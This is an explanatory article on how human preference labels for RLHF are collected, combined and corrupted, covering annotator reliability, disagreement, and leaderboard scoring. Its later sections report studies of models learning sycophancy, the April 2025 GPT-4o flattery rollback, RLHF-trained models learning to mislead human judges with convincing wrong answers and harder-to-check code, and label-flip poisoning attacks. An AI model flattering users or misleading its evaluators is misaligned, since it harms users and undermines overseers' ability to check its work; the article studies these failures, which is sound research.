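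The best model that Lv and colleagues tested may have more room to improve than they suggest. It matched the majority of three experts 65.7 percent of the time, and they treat the experts' 71.4 percent agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. But the majority of three experts is more reliable than one expert. By the same formula, if each expert is independently right 83 percent of the time, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time, and a perfect model would match it equally often.

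### One label per comparison

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, although voting would have made each label more reliable. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats this as normal practice. Its training data came with four labels per comparison, and the researchers kept one at random to "simulate typical RLHF data collection".

Like the free photographs in the earlier example, new pairs of language model outputs cost very little, so it usually makes sense to spend each label on a new pair. The reward model can also average out random labeling mistakes across similar comparisons.

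A developer with only one label for a comparison can't take a vote or measure agreement on it. If the choice is surprising, the developer can't tell whether the annotator slipped, misread the prompt or sincerely disagrees with most people. Dawid and Skene's model doesn't help either, because it requires several annotators to judge the same items.

Stiennon and colleagues partly made up for this by drawing 10 to 20 percent of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. The overlap let them estimate how reliable each person was, though not which of the other labels were wrong. They tried to clean the data by leaving out annotators with lower agreement, but this didn't improve the reward model, since someone who is right 65 percent of the time still adds information. Labels that annotators had marked as less certain were also better to include than to omit.

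Unreliable labels do more damage in testing than in training, because each one can make a correct prediction count as a mistake. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore tested models only on the strong preferences.

### Ordinary users as annotators

Chatbots sometimes show a user two replies and ask which is better. The user knows what they meant to ask and may know the subject better than a hired annotator, but they have no particular reason to read both replies. The company can't easily insert test questions into a private conversation or ask the user to repeat a comparison.

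Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest getting the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often, while careless ones will choose each about half the time. If attentive users prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½).

If μ is 74 percent, a fully attentive user will choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 will choose it in about 27.

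The company doesn't know anyone's attentiveness in advance. Like Dawid and Skene, Cai and Li alternate between estimating each user's reliability and estimating the overall pattern. They also need an outside estimate of μ, because a fully attentive user with μ at 60 percent makes the same choices on average as a mostly careless one with μ at 100 percent. A few dozen expert comparisons can provide this estimate.

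Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. They used DPO to train a language model either on all the labels or only on those from the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the trained model's reply beat the original model's.

| Preference for the stronger model (μ) | All users | Users who seem most attentive | Users who really are most attentive |
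|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

As expected, the method does not help when both replies come from the same model. Across two prompt collections and two assumed mixtures of users, filtering raised the win rate by one to six percentage points.

These gains may not carry over to real users, because the simulated ones behaved exactly as the formula assumes. In one mixture, a fifth of the users were careless, the same share that the filter removed. A real user who prefers the weaker model's style, or who asks only easy questions that both models answer well, would look careless even if they read carefully, and the filter would discard their opinions. The paid annotators in Stiennon and colleagues' project were more reliable than a user who mostly clicks at random, which may explain why filtering helped in the simulation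 but not with them.

### Training on labels that may be wrong

Instead of discarding doubtful labels, a developer can allow for mistakes in the loss. If a share f of the labels is flipped at random and p is the true preference for A, the share of labels that favour A is

(1 − f)p + f(1 − p).

With f at 20 percent, an observed share of 74 percent corresponds to a true preference of 90 percent. The correction also limits how far one very surprising label can move the scores, because the loss treats that label as a probable mistake.

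This correction depends on knowing f. Suppose the developer assumes a flip rate of 20 percent but the real rate is 10 percent. The observed share is then 82 percent, which is higher than a 20 percent flip rate could produce. The best-fitting reward gap is infinite, so overestimating f can make the reward model far too confident.

A single flip rate is also unrealistic, because people make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) adapts DPO so that the probability of a flip depends on the content and on how the two outputs relate. The method assumes that annotators' real intentions follow the Bradley–Terry model and that outside factors corrupt some labels. With one label per comparison, it has to infer which labels are wrong from patterns elsewhere in the data, so it may treat a sincere but unusual preference as an error.

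Researchers often test methods for handling wrong preference labels by adding errors to existing data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, swaps the chosen and rejected outputs in a fixed proportion of comparisons, selected at random. This is a fair test of whether a reward model can cope with random mistakes, but it doesn't cover mistakes that most annotators share.

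It also does not cover deliberate sabotage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites work in which an attacker steers a model by flipping a small, carefully chosen set of labels. Existing methods for training on a fixed data set mostly dealt with random noise, so the paper proposes versions of DPO that can withstand a limited number of flips, including those chosen by an attacker.

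A limit on the number of flipped labels doesn't help much when most annotators prefer a reply with a broken link. Their labels agree, so the few annotators who checked the link appear to be mistaken. To correct the error, the developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as an automated test of whether each link works.

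## When annotators disagree without anyone being wrong

Many comparisons can't be checked from outside, the way an automated test can check for broken links. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a song that includes an offensive word. One reply quotes the word and another masks it with asterisks. Of 100 careful annotators, 60 prefer the quoted version and 40 prefer the masked one. Nobody has misread anything, so the developer can't settle the disagreement by looking for mistakes and has to decide what it wants to use the annotators' answers for.

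### Three roles for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, annotators answer as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. In the evidence role, they help the developer learn a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or what a community believes. In the authority role, the developer has a reason to follow the annotators' answer because of who they are, much as people accept the result of a vote they lost.

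The table applies the roles to the question of whether the quoted reply is offensive. It treats this as a question about a community's standards, as Coyne does.

| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the developer recruits | People who judge sample replies as the designers do | People who together reflect the community, or who know its views well | A random, representative sample of the public |
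| What it asks | Does this reply break our policy on offensive language? | Would your community find this reply offensive? | Is this reply so offensive that the chatbot shouldn't be able to give it? |
| How it checks the answers | Against the designers' own labels, and by how often annotators agree | Without using agreement or the designers' labels, because real views differ | Without using agreement or the designers' labels, because the panel sets the standard |
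| How it combines them | Usually by majority vote | As the percentage who find it offensive | By a rule that is fair to the losing side, possibly majority vote |

Suppose 40 of the 100 annotators call the quoted reply offensive. If the annotators serve as an extension of the designers, applying the company's policy for them, and that policy allows quoted lyrics, then those 40 are wrong, and the designers could overrule all 100. If their answers serve as evidence, they show that 40 percent find the reply offensive, and the developer still has to decide whether that is too many. If the annotators have authority over the decision, a vote of 60 to 40 could settle it, even if the designers dislike the result.

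Authority is the hardest role to justify, because nobody elected the annotators. Coyne accepts that a single annotator has no authority. A group can gain it if the developer chooses members at random or to be representative, and probably only if the developer also agrees to be bound by their answers. Developers seldom agree to this explicitly.

Real projects often mix the roles. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened annotators for agreement with themselves, which fits the extension role. But their instructions told annotators to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could reasonably have applied OpenAI's view of harm, their own, or the public's. Coyne suggests vague instructions like these may partly explain why agreement in RLHF projects is often low.

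Mixing roles can also mislead the public. If a company removes the annotators who disagreed with its staff and then announces that ordinary people decided how its chatbot behaves, it appears to share responsibility for decisions it still controls.

### Keeping the disagreement

The argument for keeping disagreement is older than RLHF. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people which relation a medical sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence stating that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus. A second sentence described people using DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Annotators disagreed about whether the relation between "antibiotics" and "typhus" in that sentence was "treats" or "prevents". Their disagreement shows that the sentence is a poor example of either relation, and a single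 majority label would lose that information.

The CrowdTruth method counts how many people chose each relation for a sentence and divides each count by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. If eight people choose "cause" and six choose "side effect", the scores are 8/10 and 6/10. The sentence's highest score measures its clarity, which is 1 if everyone chooses the same single relation. Unclear sentences then count for less when the developer trains and tests a model.

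CrowdTruth still removes careless workers. It sets aside the least clear sentences, then identifies workers who regularly disagree with the crowd and rarely agree with any other worker. This protects a minority with several members, but not someone whose sincere view nobody else shares. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that models the ambiguity of workers, items and labels together, because each affects how ambiguous the others appear.

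Annotators disagree about the typhus sentence because of its wording, but they often disagree about offensive language because they themselves differ, so it matters who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each annotator in a data set would rate the toxicity of a new comment. A moderator chooses the makeup of a 12-seat jury by gender, race and political affiliation. The program repeatedly draws matching annotators from the data, predicts their ratings and combines the ratings into a verdict.

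In a test, moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-white members found in the original data. Using these juries changed 14 percent of the classifications.

Coyne counts jury learning as an example of authority, but much of the authority stays with the moderator. The moderator picks the jury's composition, which doesn't have to represent the public, and the jurors never see the comment.

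Assigning seats by demographic group is also a crude way to represent opinions. A standard model's predictions of individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotator's demographic groups to the model's input reduced the error to 0.81, and also identifying the individual annotator reduced it to 0.61.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the model allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27 percent. Prompts that range from harmless to dangerous will account for more variation than people do, but the figures suggest that two people from the same group can differ a great deal.

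Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and argue that machine learning still treats disagreement as technical noise.

### What a reward model learns from a split

If the developer of the song chatbot stores only the majority choice, its data will be the same as if all 100 annotators had preferred the quoted reply. If it stores all 100 choices, the usual formula gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and the reward model predicts that 40 percent of people prefer the masked version.

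Keeping every vote preserves information about the minority, but the next stage of training can still remove their influence on what the chatbot does. The standard objective multiplies the odds between two replies by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the language model. If the model was equally likely to give either reply beforehand, it will quote the word 60 percent of the time when β is 1, but 98 percent when β is 0.1.

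*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) covers the case where there are more than two outputs and the reward model doesn't know which group an annotator belongs to. It proves that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an output to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

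Under a Borda count, the majority's first choice can lose. Suppose the developer adds a third reply that refuses to give any lyrics. The 60 annotators rank quoting first, masking second and refusing last. The other 40 rank masking first, refusing second and quoting last.

| Reply | Preferred to quoting | Preferred to masking | Preferred to refusing | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the word | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
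| Masks the word | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refuses | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The masked reply now gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of annotators prefer the quoted one. That may be a sensible compromise, but the quoted reply would have won if the developer had left refusals out of the comparisons.

Comparisons also don't measure how much a choice matters to someone. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college applications, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80 percent of users, a loss of one point each, and benefits the other 20 percent by 20 points each. The average benefit is 3.2 points per user, but 80 percent of the comparisons go against including the information, so the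 chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many the developer collects. A developer could ask people how strongly they feel, but that would give them a reason to exaggerate, as in the reply-length example.

They propose a reward model that gives each output a range of possible scores. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one 25 percent of the time. Their model did so 13 percent of the time when each reply was judged by the bottom of its range, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

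The hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show that the method can find groups of people with different values. Judging replies by their lowest plausible score also favours whoever objects most strongly, which is more attractive for dangerous requests than for song lyrics.

A 60/40 split is also ambiguous because it could come from two camps with firm views, or from 100 people who are all torn and each choose the quoted reply 60 percent of the time. The reward gap is 0.4 in both cases. If the developer asked the same people again, those with firm views would repeat their answers, while those who were torn would do so only 52 percent of the time.

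### Answers that may not be preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should investigate this before deciding how to combine answers, because many answers may not express a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research to describe three kinds of unreliable answer:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question but responds because the task requires it.
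- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or the context.
- A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the task itself, such as a confusing scale or an annotator who didn't read the reply.

Researchers have proposed four tests of consistency. Asking the same question later can reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it can reveal constructed preferences. Reversing the order of two outputs exposes annotators who favour one position on the screen. Asking several questions about the same value shows whether someone has a coherent view of it. None of the tests detects annotators who consistently mean different things by a word. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass all four.

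Inconsistent answers can still contain information. Someone who chooses the quoted reply three times out of four has a weak preference for it, and a developer could reasonably train on that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but want to distinguish people with weak preferences from those who have none and those who respond to irrelevant details of wording.

They first looked for inconsistency in PRISM, a public data set in which people scored replies from language models. They found 44 cases where someone's scores for identical replies from the same model differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

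The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These labels are the researchers' interpretations. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they could think of no plausible preference about content like a greeting, so all 18 cases with generic content predictably ended up in that group. They also examined only inconsistent answers, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators' answers in general.

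They then used PluriHarms to test how wording affects ratings. They picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent and found that 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other in the pair.

The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though. Their ratings averaged 80 and 65, and the higher-rated one mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other presented the aim as maximising power output. A pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence, because their averages were almost the same, 48 and 49, yet 22 percent of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

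### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures depend on an unusual measure of inconsistency.

PluriHarms measured each annotator's consistency without asking anyone to rate the same prompt twice. It used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator, it then divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation within random groups of the same number of prompts, rated by the same person. A high ratio counted as inconsistent.

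But prompts on one theme can differ in how dangerous they are, so a careful person should often rate them differently. Suppose two people rate five prompts about reactors and five harmless ones. A strict annotator gives every reactor prompt 100 and the others 0. Their ratings don't vary within the reactor theme, so their ratio is 0. A lenient annotator gives 100 to the two most dangerous reactor prompts and 0 to the rest. Their ratio is about 1.7. The lenient annotator looks inconsistent, even though both might give the same ratings again a month later.

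This could help explain why the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is linked to permissive judgments, but their measure of inconsistency may partly be detecting permissiveness itself. Filtering out one half of the annotators would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups.

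The team simulated panels of five annotators to count how many labels changed. Panels from the consistent half gave a different majority label than panels from the whole group for 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so for 11. The 18.6 percent figure appears to add these together. If so, removing inconsistent annotators changed about 11 percent of the labels.

Even that figure probably wouldn't apply to ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose nearly two-thirds of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in ratings can reverse a majority. The analysis also doesn't include a comparison with removing half the annotators at random, which would presumably have changed some labels too.

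The experiment shows that labels for borderline prompts depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but not that the annotators it removed had no real preferences. If they were just more lenient, filtering them out would remove one side of a genuine disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

Repeating questions would be a more direct test. The paper recommends repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In its example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

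### The case for a single standard

Some developers need labels that follow set rules rather than annotators' personal opinions. For example, a social media company may be training a model to enforce its own rules. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators label according to their own beliefs. The paper argues that a data set should aim for one or the other, because a mixture neither measures opinion nor applies a consistent rule.

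Three groups of 20 annotators labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. In the first group, annotators said whether they personally found each post hateful, and any two of them agreed 74 percent of the time on average (a kappa of 0.20, which corrects for chance agreement). The second group applied detailed guidelines and agreed 94 percent of the time (a kappa of 0.78). The third group had only a short definition of hate speech and agreed no more often than the first. Detailed guidelines can therefore remove most disagreement, but a brief definition may barely reduce it.

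A written standard also makes it easier to hold a company accountable, because people can read the guidelines and object to a particular rule. They can't do that when the standard is the average of many private opinions. Coyne likewise notes that extension keeps responsibility with the developer, which can't blame the annotators for a rule it wrote.

Aroyo and Welty object that detailed guidelines raise agreement without improving quality, because they force people to give answers they don't believe. One project's guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as unchanging, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the US capital counted as placing her there. Röttger and colleagues' experiment doesn't address this objection, since it measured only agreement. But the objection is weaker when the company's rule is itself the standard, because someone can apply a hate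 speech policy correctly while thinking the policy is wrong.

*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites research which found that better guidelines and checks on workers don't resolve truly ambiguous cases. The people who write the guidelines also have to decide what to require, and they may disagree as much as the annotators would have.

### Matching the method to the question

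A single standard makes most sense when the developer is entitled to set it, as with a chatbot's tone or a company's content policy. It also suits clearly dangerous requests. If 40 percent of annotators saw nothing wrong with instructions for disabling a reactor's safety systems, a developer would still have good reason to train the model to refuse every time. For these tasks, trained annotators and detailed guidelines are appropriate, and disagreement usually means that someone made a mistake or a rule needs rewriting.

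Factual questions have one right answer too, but the designers can't choose it. When annotators disagree about the dose of a medicine, the designers need to consult a pharmacist or a reliable reference, because a representative sample of the public would be little help.

The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when the developer wants to know what a community thinks. If the question is whether people find a quoted song lyric offensive, "40 percent do" is a more accurate answer than "no". Instead of treating the minority as mistaken, the developer could use that figure to offer a setting or have the chatbot ask the user. The developer should first repeat some questions to check that the split reflects stable views.

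Coyne reserves authority for questions that reasonable people persistently disagree about and the public has a stake in, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. Ordinary preference data doesn't qualify for this role, because neither the way annotators are selected nor the developer's commitments give the annotators the standing of a representative panel.

One reply can raise several of these questions at once. The song lyrics might be inaccurate, break the company's policy and offend some listeners. Coyne recommends asking about each separately, with different annotators and different ways of combining their answers. The developer then has to decide how to weigh accuracy against offence. Again, it can set the balance itself, find out what people want, or let a representative group decide.

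## What raters reward when they cannot check an answer

The right dose of a medicine is a matter of fact, but annotators who have no time to look it up may prefer a reply that gives the wrong dose. They can see immediately whether a reply is long, confident and well organised, so they tend to judge it by those features.

Suppose a reply contains an invented statistic that 80 percent of annotators would believe. One annotator's label has an 80 percent chance of being wrong, and the majority vote of 11 annotators has a 99 percent chance. Extra votes don't help because every annotator reads the same misleading reply. RLHF can then spread the mistake, as with replies that contain broken links.

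### Confident wrong answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much tone matters. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to make some replies cautious and others assertive. Workers from Prolific then marked the errors in each reply. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers carefully checked 300 replies themselves. The table leaves out replies in which the model refused to answer.

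| Tone of the reply | Replies with factual errors, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive replies, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 replies of each kind, so the differences between kinds in their figures could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between their figures and the workers'.

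The workers paid enough attention to notice when a reply didn't fit the request. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a reply with one written for a different request, and workers rated the misplaced reply lower more than 97 percent of the time. The instructions told workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of replies, at a median of more than £13 an hour. A typical pair therefore took under three minutes, which left little time to look anything up.

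Voting may have hidden some errors that workers found. Hosking and colleagues generally took the most common of four answers. If each of four people independently spots an error 30 percent of the time, and a tie counts as half, the vote records that error only 22 percent of the time, even though at least one person spots it 76 percent of the time. A developer looking for factual errors may therefore do better to investigate every report than to take a vote, although some reports will be false alarms.

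Workers who gave only an overall score rated assertive replies higher, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality, though good replies may simply sound more assertive. Scores rose with length until replies became repetitive. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did, probably because anyone can recognise a refusal.

### Agreement with the user

People may also reward a reply for agreeing with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origins in 15,000 of Anthropic's preference comparisons. They used a language model to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching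 the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to choose a truthful reply.

Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they showed five crowd workers a reply that corrected the user and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The workers could not use the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 gave a higher score to the reply that agreed with the user for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions.

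The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts. But the workers were judging someone else's misconception, and a user who believes it may be harder to persuade.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since narrowed the explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that a model should agree with a user who is right. They had a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In tests, its grades matched people's judgments about 92 percent of the time.

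They applied this to three data sets: comparisons that crowd workers made for Anthropic, public votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

| Comparisons | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
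| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| The user makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| The user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People's overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is reasonable, which is evidence against the simple account that annotators everywhere reward flattery. But the data could still encourage flattery. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly in the last row, where the user was wrong. A reward model could also learn from many valid claims that agreement scores well, and generalise this to invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correcting.

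Sycophancy may have sources other than annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a user's profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models treat a user's statement as evidence and give it too much weight. When a prompt also contained a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models more often agreed with the source. This explanation is compatible with annotators being a source of sycophancy, since training on people's preferences could affect how much weight a model gives to users' statements.

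### Training that makes errors harder to spot

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF affects how well people judge a model's answers. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could count people's mistakes.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Annotators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would have taken roughly 15 minutes. In the programming task, annotators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. In both tasks, annotators earned more money for correct judgments.

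The team trained one reading model with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, annotators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the team imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

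| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the rate at which people approved their answers by 6 to 14 percentage points. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, yet their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and seemed better supported. Their wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the annotators' own tests.

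In the first row, people ended up doing worse than a coin toss, so voting would make the labels even less accurate.

The annotators' errors weren't independent either. In the programming task, two annotators' judgments had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. (A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.) If the judgments had only the truth in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The annotators must also have reacted in the same way to something else, perhaps the results of simple tests.

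This limits what a developer can gain by averaging. If c is the correlation between annotators, the correlation between the average of n judgments and the truth is

0.49 × √n / √(1 + (n − 1)c).

When c is 0.63, using five annotators instead of one raises the correlation with the truth from 0.49 to 0.58, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.62. If c were 0.24, five would raise it to 0.78, and a large enough group would bring it close to 1.

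Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Annotators spent about as much time on the trained models' answers as on answers from before the training, and most individual annotators got worse at judging answers. A model rewarded for correct answers became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and only ten students judged the programs, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. The problem could still get worse as models improve, because the errors that remain are probably the ones people find hardest to see.

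### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A ChatGPT update is a public example of what can happen when a developer rewards approval. OpenAI finished releasing the update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

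OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that feedback from the buttons probably increased the sycophancy further. Other changes, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, may also have contributed. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

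The company's checks before the release went as follows.

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that decided a release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy.

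OpenAI had to choose between the A/B test and the testers' impressions, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check because, like the new reward signal, it measured user approval. If users like flattery, training on their approval makes the model more flattering, and the change then looks like an improvement in the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI (2026)* cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, so users may not report the problem.

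The timing of feedback also matters. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone can press thumbs-up immediately after reading encouraging advice, but may need weeks to find out whether it was good.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the A/B results looked good.

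### How public votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena uses people's approval to compare models from different companies. The site began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor enters any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better reply or declares a tie.

Counting each model's wins would reward models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, as a developer does when training a reward model, except that each language model gets a single score. If one model leads another by d points, its expected chance of winning a vote is

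1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives a 64 percent chance of winning. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76 percent of the time, even if the site has never paired A with C.

Arena can cover new and open-ended requests that a fixed test would miss, but its voters are anonymous and have no particular reason to check an answer. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, grew suspicious when a Gemini model that had disappointed him ranked far above the rest. He also noticed small models with little knowledge of the world near the top.

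### Private tests and selective reporting

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million Arena votes on 243 models. They found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Publishing the highest score among many versions exaggerates how good that version is. If 27 versions are equally good and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

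Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on Arena prompts. They recommended that the site publish every score, limit private testing to perhaps three versions at a time, and treat all companies' models alike when choosing which to show or retire. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said their concerns had begun with the treatment of their own models.

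Arena disputed much of the paper. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test privately. It estimated that picking the best of 50 private tests raised a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which adds less than two percentage points to the chance of winning, and said that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Arena also objected that a language model, not people, had judged the ArenaHard experiment. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

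One of the disagreements is mostly about definitions. Arena complained that the paper put open models' share of the data at only 8.8 percent, when the true share was 40.9 percent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding Singh and colleagues' published estimate for models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6 percent.

Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck. But private testing also lets a company find the version whose style voters like most, and new votes will confirm that choice. Arena considers this legitimate because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best models. That argument works only if the version voters prefer is also the best one. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place. Users who tried the public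 release were less impressed, possibly because Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

### Correcting for style

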